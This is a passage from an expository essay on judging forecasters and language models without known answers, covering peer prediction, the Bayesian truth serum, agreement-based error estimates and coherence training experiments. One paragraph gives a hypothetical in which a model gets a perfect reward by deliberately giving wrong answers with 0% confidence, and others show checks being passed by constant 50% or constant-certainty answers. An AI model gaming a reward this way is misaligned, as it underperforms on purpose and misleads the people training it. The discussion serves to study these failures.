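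Karger and colleagues tested this with 1,284 people, who forecast ten quantities such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases a few weeks ahead. They offered one group prizes for accuracy and another group prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters. A control group had no incentive to be accurate. On a scale where 0 is the control group's average error and lower is better, the median score was −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the matching group, and −0.34 for the control group. When the researchers scored the whole range each person gave, rather than only the middle estimate, the accuracy group did slightly better than the matching group (−0.61 against −0.51).

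These results show that reciprocal scoring can motivate people about as well as real outcomes do, but not that it would work without a panel of proven forecasters for people to predict. In Karger and colleagues' example, three forecasters win a prize only if they all give the same estimate of deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all say 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modeling. Each of these is an *equilibrium*, which means nobody can gain by changing only their own answer. If everyone knows that one of the three will always do the careful work, only 500 million remains an equilibrium.

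Accurately predicting other people's forecasts may be a sign of skill. In *Metapredictions as Tools for Identifying Talented Forecasters*, Helmer, Zhu and colleagues (2024) asked people to make their own forecasts and to predict what average forecasters and superforecasters would say. Those who predicted others well also tended to forecast well.

### Paying for honest answers

*Peer prediction*, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, rewards people for reporting what they privately observed. Suppose two people each toss the coin from the earlier example once in private and report the result. The organizer treats a report of heads as a 0.68 forecast that the other person will report heads, and a report of tails as a 0.32 forecast of heads, then scores the forecast with the Brier rule.

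Suppose one person sees heads and expects the other to be honest. Reporting heads gives an expected score of 0.68 × 0.32² + 0.32 × 0.68² ≈ 0.22, where lower is better. Reporting tails gives 0.68 × 0.68² + 0.32 × 0.32² ≈ 0.35. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium. But if both people always report heads, each scores 0.32² ≈ 0.10, which is better than honesty, and neither can gain by changing alone. Witkowski and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed on whether such equilibria cause problems in practice.

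The organizer also has to know the odds in advance, such as the 80% and 20% for the coin. Drazen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum* (2004) avoids this by asking each person for their own answer and the share of people they expect to give each answer.

Suppose 100 people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but 60 say yes, because Philadelphia is much more famous, and 40 say no. Suppose everyone also knows that about 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and about 60% would if it were not. Someone who initially thinks the two possibilities are equally likely, and treats their own answer as evidence, will predict as follows.

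| Answer | Share giving it | Credence that Philadelphia is the capital | Predicted share of yes answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 60% | 0.6 | 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78% |
| No | 40% | 0.2 | 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 60% = 66% |

The average prediction is 73% yes and 27% no, but 40% of people actually answer no, so "no" is more common than people predicted. In 2017, Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed choosing this *surprisingly popular* answer instead of the majority's. "No" is correct in this case because every prediction of the yes share is a mixture of 90% and 60%. The true share is 60%, so every prediction must be too high.

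The truth serum turns the same comparison into a score for each person:

log(actual share of your answer / average predicted share) + Σ actual share × log(your predicted share / actual share)

The sum covers all possible answers, and the average is a geometric mean. The first part rewards surprisingly popular answers, and the second penalizes inaccurate predictions. With natural logarithms, people who say no get 0.42 for their answer and lose 0.01 for their prediction. People who say yes get −0.20 for their answer and lose another 0.08 for their prediction.

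People who say yes don't know this in advance. They expect 78% of respondents to say yes and the average prediction to be about 75%, so they expect "yes" to be surprisingly popular and have no reason to lie. Prelec proved that honesty is an equilibrium if there are many respondents who share the same background beliefs and use Bayes' rule to update on their own opinions. It is not the only equilibrium, because all the scores would stay the same if everyone swapped yes and no in both their answers and their predictions. Karger and colleagues cite evidence that the method nevertheless makes people more honest in online surveys.

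Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, describe the method as promising for questions the majority gets wrong. It can fail badly when people don't share background beliefs. Suppose 10% of people believe a rumor that a governor will resign, and they expect 15% to believe it. Everyone else hasn't heard the rumor and expects 2% to believe it. The average prediction is 3.3%, less than the 10% who actually believe the rumor, so it is surprisingly popular whether or not it is true.

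### Estimating error rates from agreement

The pattern of agreement among several judges can reveal how often each of them is wrong. Witkowski and colleagues used a simple version of this idea to check their own test. When they compared pairs of forecasters by Brier score on two separate sets of 30 questions, both sets favored the same forecaster 71% of the time. If each set identifies the better forecaster with probability c, and their errors are independent, then they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

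c² + (1 − c)² = 0.71

The solution above 0.5 is c ≈ 0.82. The same reasoning implies that proxy scores, with their 65% agreement, identified the better forecaster about 73% of the time.

Three judges don't have to be equally good for this to work. Suppose they answer yes-or-no questions with accuracies p₁, p₂ and p₃, and their errors are independent. If a₁₂ is how often judges 1 and 2 agree, then

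2a₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

and similarly for the other pairs. Combining the three equations gives

(2p₁ − 1)² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1)

If judges 1 and 2 agree 74% of the time, 1 and 3 agree 66%, and 2 and 3 agree 62%, the right-hand side is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. Judge 1 is therefore right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for judge 2 and 70% for judge 3. Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same agreement rates, so someone using the method must assume that the judges are mostly better than chance.

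In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a more general method. It allows any number of possible answers and different error rates for each judge depending on the true answer. A doctor, for example, may often miss a disease but seldom diagnose it in someone who doesn't have it. The method starts with a rough guess at the correct answers, such as the majority's answers. It estimates each judge's error rates from that guess, uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

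All these calculations assume that, given the correct answer, one judge's mistake does not make another's more likely. Suppose judge 1 is right 90% of the time, while judges 2 and 3 rely on the same handbook, always give the same answer and are right 70% of the time. Judge 1 agrees with each of them 66% of the time, and they agree with each other 100% of the time. For judge 1, the formula gives 0.32 × 0.32 / 1 = 0.1024, which implies an accuracy of 66%. For judges 2 and 3, it gives an accuracy of 100%. No one could detect these errors from the answers alone, because two perfect judges and an independent one who is right 66% of the time would produce the same pattern.

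### Ranking AI models without correct answers

Developers often use language models to grade other models' answers. In *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) asked when such grades can rank the models correctly if nobody knows the true grades. They assumed unlimited data, so only the judges' errors could cause a wrong ranking.

If a judge grades answers only as pass or fail, one judge is enough to rank models by accuracy, as long as it has the same error rates for every model and is more likely to pass right answers than wrong ones. For example, if a judge passes 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, a model that is right 60% of the time gets a pass rate of 60%, and one that is right 80% of the time gets 70%. The pass rates rank the models correctly, even though they can differ from the true accuracies. If judges treat their own answers differently, the ranking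 can still be recovered with at least two judges and four models.

With three or more grades, the same assumptions don't guarantee a correct ranking. In this invented example, a judge grades two models from 1 to 3.

| | Graded 1 | Graded 2 | Graded 3 | True average if the judge is always right | True average if the judge gives a 1 to a fifth of the answers that deserve a 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
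| Model A | 36% | 16% | 48% | 2.12 | 2.16 |
| Model B | 20% | 56% | 24% | 2.04 | 2.18 |

Model A is better if the judge is accurate, and model B is better if the judge is slightly harsh on middling answers. More grades from the same judge would not show whether it is accurate or harsh. Vossler and colleagues recommend stating assumptions about the judges' errors and checking how much the ranking changes as those assumptions vary. Large differences between models may hold under any reasonable assumption.

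Pass-or-fail grading is safer, but it still depends on the judge making errors at the same rate for every model. Suppose the judge above makes many of the same mistakes as the weaker model and passes 90% of that model's wrong answers. The weaker model's pass rate then rises from 60% to 84%, above the better model's 70%.

### A lone dissenter and a shared mistake

Suppose one forecaster in a hundred has found a good reason to give an event a probability of 0.9, while everyone else says 0.2. Proxy scoring gives the dissenter a penalty of about 0.49. Reciprocal scoring encourages the dissenter to say 0.2, which hides the discovery. The surprisingly popular method is unlikely to help, because a view held by 1% of respondents is surprisingly popular only if respondents predict, on average, that fewer than 1% hold it.

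Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people in the other group has an independent 10% chance of finding the same fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so the dissenter can safely use it. Large teams help more with a fact in an obscure article than with an original argument, which the other group may never think of or reject.

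A long record also protects people who dissent only occasionally. Someone who is 0.1 away from the crowd on 29 questions and 0.7 away on one has an average penalty of 0.026. Someone who is always 0.2 away has a worse average, 0.04. A forecaster who often disagrees with the crowd and is right has no such protection, and only outcomes can show that the disagreement was justified.

The opposite problem arises when most of a group learns from the same mistaken source. Suppose ten models trained on an encyclopedia with an error give a false claim a probability of 0.95, and an eleventh trained on a corrected edition gives it 0.05. Scored against the average of the others, each of the ten gets a penalty of about 0.008 and the eleventh gets 0.81, although their true squared errors are 0.90 and 0.0025, respectively. Pushing the average away from 0.5 would strengthen the mistake, and Dawid and Skene's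 method would rate the ten models as highly accurate.

Hege and Kutyniok's results suggest that shared mistakes of this kind did not dominate the forecasting questions they studied, since their proxy scores matched the outcomes well. The results are less reassuring about moral or philosophical questions, where no outcome could reveal a shared mistake. A judge can at least ask where each reasoner's information came from and test the group on checkable questions in the same field. If two models are each wrong on 20% of those questions and their errors are independent, they should both be wrong on about 4%. If they are both wrong on 15%, they share most of their mistakes, and their agreement on other questions is little better evidence than one model's answer.

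## Using the criteria together and training towards them

A poor reasoner can meet almost any single criterion, so a judge will usually want to apply several. How much a second criterion adds depends on how closely it correlates with the first. Suppose that coherence and repeatability each correlate at 0.4 with accuracy. If they correlate at 0.9 with each other, the average of the two scores correlates with accuracy at 0.41, hardly better than either score alone. If they correlate at only 0.2, the average correlates with accuracy at 0.52.

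### Do people who meet one criterion meet the others?

Mellers and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had examined accuracy, coherence, repeatability and discrimination together. They ran two online surveys six months apart. The first included 173 superforecasters, 75 regular forecasters and 92 undergraduates. The second included 67 superforecasters, 90 regular forecasters and 186 undergraduates. The regular forecasters, who had entered the same tournaments as the superforecasters, had no training in probability and worked alone.

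The results for repeatability were mixed. When people put numbers on phrases such as "likely", the event described affected the numbers from all three groups about equally. Superforecasters gave narrower ranges for a phrase's meaning, though. In the second survey, their range for "almost certain" covered 20 percentage points on average, compared with 32 for regular forecasters and 39 for undergraduates. Mellers and colleagues count a narrow range as a sign of consistency, though it does not test repeatability directly. The results for discrimination were clearer. In the second survey, the choice of phrase affected superforecasters' numbers about twice as much as undergraduates' (0.181 against 0.092, with regular forecasters at 0.129).

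The largest differences were in coherence, which the second survey tested with five problems that require Bayes' rule. In one, 10 of every 1,000 people have HIV and all 10 test positive, but so do 40 of the others. Someone who tests positive therefore has a 10/50, or 20%, chance of having HIV. The table shows how many people came within one percentage point of the right answer.

| Question | Right answer | Superforecasters | Regular forecasters | Undergraduates |
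|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a person who tests positive have HIV? | 20% | 78% | 49% | 44% |
| Did a plain cookie come from the first jar? | 60% | 55% | 28% | 28% |
| Is an engine part that fails inspection cracked? | 47% | 46% | 19% | 6% |
| Does a woman with a positive mammogram have cancer? | 8% | 40% | 18% | 11% |
| Did a black ball come from the first urn? | 29% | 34% | 13% | 5% |

When superforecasters got a problem wrong, they were usually as far off as other people who got it wrong. Their advantage was that more of them knew Bayes' rule or thought to apply it. In the first survey, they were also better than undergraduates at declining a medical test that could not change the treatment (71% against 38%). They were not reliably better at this than regular forecasters (63%).

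Across all the participants, the criteria were only weakly related.

| Pair of criteria | First survey | Second survey |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence and repeatability | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Coherence and discrimination | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Repeatability and discrimination | 0.22 | 0.39 |

The last pair may have the highest correlations because both measures come from the same task. Someone who reads "almost certain" as 98% scores well on discrimination and has little room to give a wide range.

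Mellers and colleagues then combined all the measures into one score, which correlated with being a superforecaster at 0.46 in the first survey and 0.60 in the second. Correcting for measurement error raised these correlations to 0.73 and 0.84, and the researchers suggest that good judgment may be more of a single ability than psychologists had supposed. The correction divides each correlation by the square root of the combined score's reliability, and that reliability works out to about 0.51 for the second survey. But the reliability is calculated from how strongly the measures correlate with each other, so the correction treats everything they don't share as error and is too large if coherence and repeatability are really different skills.

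Intelligence probably explains only some of the overlap. Mellers and colleagues cite correlations with intelligence of 0.23 for forecasting accuracy and 0.20 to 0.35 for Stanovich and West's measures of rational thinking. Results from the Adult Decision-Making Competence battery, which Wändi Bruine de Bruin, Andrew Parker and Baruch Fischhoff published in 2007, also suggest a partly shared ability. Its seven tasks include tests of framing, coherence in judging risks and overconfidence. People performed fairly consistently across the tasks, and those with higher total scores reported fewer bad outcomes from their own decisions, even after the researchers controlled for cognitive ability.

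### Which scores move together in language models

Scores for different qualities of a model's reasoning can be closely related because of how researchers calculate them. Pathak and colleagues had a language model grade written reasoning on four qualities. Its marks for faithfulness, coherence and usefulness correlated with one another at 0.90 to 0.98, while its marks for factual grounding correlated with those three at only 0.35 to 0.61. The four marks therefore provide about two separate pieces of information. Faithfulness, coherence and usefulness may really go together, but the same grader gave all the marks after seeing the correct answer, so its overall assessment of the reasoning could have influenced each one.

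Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2026), in *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs*, calculated six scores in different ways to avoid relying on a single grader. They tested seven models on four sets of questions, which gave 28 combinations. Correctness had a correlation of 0.928 with consistency, meaning the same final answer in three attempts, and −0.083 with local coherence, meaning that no sentence of the reasoning contradicts the next. Phi-2, a small model, had the lowest correctness (0.43) and the highest local coherence (0.86).

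There are reasons to doubt both results. The program that scored the answers sometimes failed to recognize one. On yes-or-no questions, at least two of any three answers must match, so the consistency score should never fall below one third, yet one model scored 0.287. Unrecognized answers also count as incorrect, so they lower both consistency and correctness scores and strengthen the correlation between them. Two of the other scores are linked to correctness by definition, because robustness counts only questions the model first answered correctly and efficiency includes correctness in its formula. A one-sentence reply gets a perfect score for local coherence because it has no pair of sentences that could contradict each other.

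Calibration seems to be separate from acting on one's beliefs. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (2025) reports that models often bet against their own confident predictions, and abandon answers they are confident in while keeping ones they doubt. Better calibrated models were sometimes less consistent in these ways than weaker ones.

### Passing several tests without knowing anything

Two criteria can be weakly correlated among ordinary reasoners and still be satisfied by the same trick. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks, as Paleka and colleagues note. The same forecaster also gives the same answer every time, never gives in to flattery, has a Martingale Score of zero, and is calibrated on any set of questions where half the answers are yes. These results are not independent evidence of skill, because the same trick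 produces all of them. Measuring discrimination exposes the trick, as does any test of whether the forecaster responds to relevant evidence.

Constant certainty is another such trick. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) measured a Qwen model's confidence both by asking it how sure it was of an answer and by taking 16 answers to each question and counting how many matched. They then compared two-step questions with their easier second steps. In an invented example, a tester asks "Who is the mayor of the city where the company's founder was born?", then reveals that the founder was born in Lyon and asks "Who is the mayor of Lyon?"

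The model was less confident on the easier question 31% of the time when confidence was measured by counting matching answers. The rate was 4.9% when measured by the model's stated confidence, but only because it nearly always said it was almost certain. Matta and colleagues also added up its stated confidence in rival answers to the same question, and the total averaged about 6 instead of 1.

The 31% probably overstates how often the model was incoherent. A coherent reasoner might be 90% sure that the founder was born in Paris, and know the mayor of Paris but not the mayor of Lyon. On learning that the founder was born in Lyon, it should become less confident about who is mayor of the founder's birthplace. Chance differences between sets of 16 answers would produce other apparent violations.

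An average over many checks can also hide large inconsistencies. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) found that a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters had a median incoherence of 0.0001 across several kinds of check. The model was almost certain of most of its answers, which makes many checks easy to pass. But when Dragonevskiy asked it about the same claims in Russian and in English, its credences differed by more than 50 percentage points for 13% of them.

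### When the criterion becomes the target

Selecting reasoners on a criterion is less risky than training them on it. The coherence questionnaire described earlier had a correlation of −0.41 with forecasting error. The highest scorer among 100 people will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above average on the questionnaire, so they should be about one standard deviation better than average at forecasting. But if all 100 take a short course on the questionnaire's rules first, their scores may rise without any improvement in their forecasts. The scores will then be a weaker guide to who forecasts well. This is an example of *Goodhart's law*, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target.

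Paleka and colleagues tested something close to this with a program called ArbitrageForecaster. It works in three steps:

1. It takes a question and writes a logically related one, such as its negation.
2. It asks an ordinary model, in this case GPT-4o mini, for a forecast on each.
3. It adjusts the two forecasts until they are consistent, and reports the adjusted forecast for the original question.

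If the model gives 0.6 to both a claim and its negation, the program reports 0.5. The program's answers to different questions can still conflict. If the model gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase, and 0.7 to a paraphrase of that paraphrase, the program reports about 0.55 for the first and 0.65 for the second, because it compares each question only with the next. Repeating the whole procedure reduces the conflict, but with pairs of questions, four rounds require 16 forecasts from the model for every one reported.

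With each round, the program became more consistent on the checks it used for its adjustments. The gain was largest for negation, smaller for paraphrase and smallest for expected evidence. Adjusting for both negation and paraphrase improved consistency on both. But neither its consistency on other checks nor the accuracy of its forecasts reliably improved.

This is consistent with the theorem that moving to the nearest coherent credences always improves accuracy. The theorem guarantees a smaller total error on the claim and its negation, but the program reports only its credence in the claim it was asked about. If the claim is true and the credences in it and its negation both move from 0.6 to 0.5, the squared error on the claim rises from 0.16 to 0.25. The error on the negation falls from 0.36 to 0.25, so the total falls from 0.52 to 0.50.

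Dragonevskiy tried similar repairs on a smaller Qwen model, also without training it. Reconciling claims with their negations raised accuracy from 52.7% to 61.2%. Forcing paraphrases to agree lowered it from 50.0% to 46.8%.

Rewards for other criteria can also backfire. Suppose a trainer rewards a model only for a low Brier score on its confidence that its own answer is right. A model that honestly reports 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time scores 0.21 on average. A model that deliberately gives a wrong answer and reports 0% confidence scores a perfect 0.

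### The case for training on coherence

There is still a good argument for training models to be coherent, because learning to predict text can make them incoherent. Dragonevskiy imagines a collection of texts in which half of the writers assert a claim and half deny it, and a writer's style is a clue to which side they are on. Suppose 70% of formal writers assert the claim, but only 30% of casual writers do. A model that predicts these texts perfectly will give the claim a credence of 0.7 when the question is formal and 0.3 when it is casual. The model correctly predicts what such writers would say, but the style of a question is no evidence about whether the claim is true. More text of the same kind would not fix this, since the model already predicts the text perfectly.

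*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes using theorems from decision theory to design penalties for incoherence. For probabilities, the penalty is the guaranteed profit that Andrews and Sarkar used to measure incoherence. It is zero exactly when some set of coherent credences fits all the model's answers. A model with no penalty has therefore passed every test of coherence that those answers allow, whereas the usual benchmarks test only selected rules. A trainer can generate the questions automatically and doesn't need to know the correct answers.

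Andrews describes a similar penalty for inconsistent choices. Suppose a shopper with $10 buys 2 apples and 4 loaves when apples cost $1 and loaves cost $2. When the prices are swapped, the shopper buys 4 apples and 2 loaves. Each time, the other basket would have cost $8. No fixed set of tastes explains both purchases if the shopper always prefers having more. The penalty is 0.2, because the shopper could have bought the other basket with 20% less money. A further penalty applies when no single set of credences and tastes explains a model's choices under uncertainty.

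The proposal includes no training experiment, and Andrews stresses that a fully coherent model could have terrible beliefs and goals. Andrews also cites a 2025 study in which Chandak and colleagues trained a model on the outcomes of forecasting questions, and its forecasts became more coherent even though the training did not target coherence. Improving accuracy can therefore improve coherence, although Paleka and colleagues did not reliably improve accuracy by repairing incoherent forecasts.

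In *Rethinking LLM Confidence* (ICML 2026), Matta, Naphade and Zou trained a model directly on coherence. Their method uses four types of check to find probabilities that would give a bookmaker a guaranteed profit, and penalizes the model for them. It improved coherence more than training on the Brier score did, both on questions like those used in training and on different ones. The comparison measured coherence, so it does not show which method makes a model more accurate.

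In his first experiment, Dragonevskiy trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on facts with known answers, and penalized it when its credences in a claim and its negation did not add up to 1 or when its answers differed between Russian and English. Across four training runs, its median incoherence on negations fell from 0.237 to 0.003. But two of the runs went badly wrong, and the model did no better than chance on questions such as whether A is larger than C, given that A is larger than B and B is larger than C. Dragonevskiy found two kinds of failure, one in which every credence was close to 0.5 and another in which the credences were extreme and consistent with one another but unrelated to the truth.

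The second experiment also scored the credences used in the coherence checks against the truth wherever it was known. Dragonevskiy weakened the penalty and kept the best version of the model from each run, judged partly by its factual accuracy. This time 8 of 10 runs met the standard for stability. Four more runs with the original, stronger penalty also did well on average, so the weaker penalty was probably not what prevented the failures.

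| Model | Median incoherence on negations | Average guaranteed profit between languages | Accuracy on new facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.237 | 0.097 | 55% |
| Trained on facts only | 0.282 | 0.116 | 83% |
| Trained on facts and coherence | 0.0015 | 0.041 | 85% |

Coherence training did not reduce accuracy, but its two-point gain over training on facts alone could easily be due to chance. The coherence penalty did improve consistency between languages beyond what known answers could. When Dragonevskiy removed the penalty and kept the rest, incoherence on negations still fell to 0.118, but the profit between languages stayed at 0.137, no better than after training on facts alone.

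The benefit also extended further than ArbitrageForecaster's. Incoherence on chains of comparisons, which the penalty did not cover, fell from 0.0036 to 0.0015, whereas training on facts alone raised it to 0.020. However, all the trained models were small. One of the four runs at 7 billion parameters failed badly, with 51% accuracy on facts. Four further runs with different settings avoided such failures.

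### Consistent answers that are false

A more ambitious use of coherence is to find out what a model knows when nobody can supply the right answers. In 2025, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues introduced Internal Coherence Maximization, which searches for a set of answers that don't logically contradict one another and in which the model finds each answer likely given the others. The model then trains on those answers. On tests of mathematical solutions and common misconceptions, this worked about as well as training on the correct answers.

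The obvious objection is that many false sets of answers are as consistent as the true one. With ten unrelated claims, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to call each claim true or false and its negation the opposite. All of them are consistent, but only one is entirely true. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues made this objection in 2023 to an earlier method for finding knowledge in a model's internal activity, which searched for features that behaved consistently under negation. They proved that arbitrary features could pass this test, and showed experimentally that such methods sometimes found another prominent feature of the text instead of knowledge. Dragonevskiy makes the same point about bets, noting that a bookmaker cannot exploit a flat-earther whose beliefs are coherent.

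Mutual predictability partly answers the objection because it requires more than logical consistency. A model is trained on many texts in which true claims appear together, so given that ships disappear hull first over the horizon, it assigns a higher probability to the Earth being round. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) develops this idea by treating Wen and colleagues' method, along with debate between models, as a search for the behavior that fits together best given what a model has already learned. It describes an algorithm that repeatedly picks one question and answers it again given all the other current answers. In preliminary experiments, this kind of coherence was a better indicator of truthfulness than another model's verdict.

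But the answers of a flat-earther, or of anyone who shares a popular misconception, also predict one another. The method should therefore work best where the truth is the most prominent pattern in the model's training data. It is plausible that the truth is that prominent for arithmetic, but much less certain for disputed moral questions.

### Safeguards

Anyone who trains a reasoner on some types of check should judge it on types kept out of the training. New questions of the same type are not enough, since ArbitrageForecaster improved on the types of check it used but not reliably on the rest. In Dragonevskiy's first experiment, training on negation and on agreement between languages almost eliminated incoherence on negations, but left incoherence on claims joined by "and" at about its original level (0.070 before training and 0.069 after). That was still better than training on facts alone,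 which raised incoherence on those claims to 0.118.

It is also useful to test a model on new wording. Dragonevskiy trained a second model, Phi-3.5, on negations that used one Russian phrase and tested it on another. Its incoherence rose from almost zero to 0.005, compared with 0.126 for a model trained only on facts, so most of what it had learned carried over to the new phrase.

A reasoner trained on a fixed list of checks can learn to pass just those checks, so Andrews and Paleka et al. both suggest having a second model look for checks that the reasoner will fail. Dragonevskiy has shown on a small scale that this can work. A simple program received eight possible sets of bets at a time. Four relied on a real logical relation and four on a false one, and the program wasn't told which were which. It learned to put about 75% of its stakes on the real ones, up from about 50%. Training against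 this program made the language model about as coherent as training against the best possible bettor, although accuracy on chains of comparisons varied more between runs.

A judge should also check how much a model's credences vary, to catch a model that gives 50% to everything or is always certain. Dragonevskiy did this by comparing models' credences about real things with their credences about invented ones. SmolLM3 was much more confident about the real things, as it should be. The Qwen model with 7 billion parameters was almost certain on nearly every question, so its low incoherence was weak evidence of good judgment.

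None of these safeguards reliably catches a model whose credences are varied and consistent but false. Detecting such a model requires some questions with known answers, though not always many. If a model's accuracy falls from 85% to 50%, as it roughly did in the worst runs, 50 questions are enough to make this obvious. If it falls from 85% to 80%, it would take more than 200 questions for the drop to reach twice its standard error. The trainer has to keep these questions out of the training data and replace them once they have influenced which version of the model to keep, because accuracy on a fixed set can become a target too.
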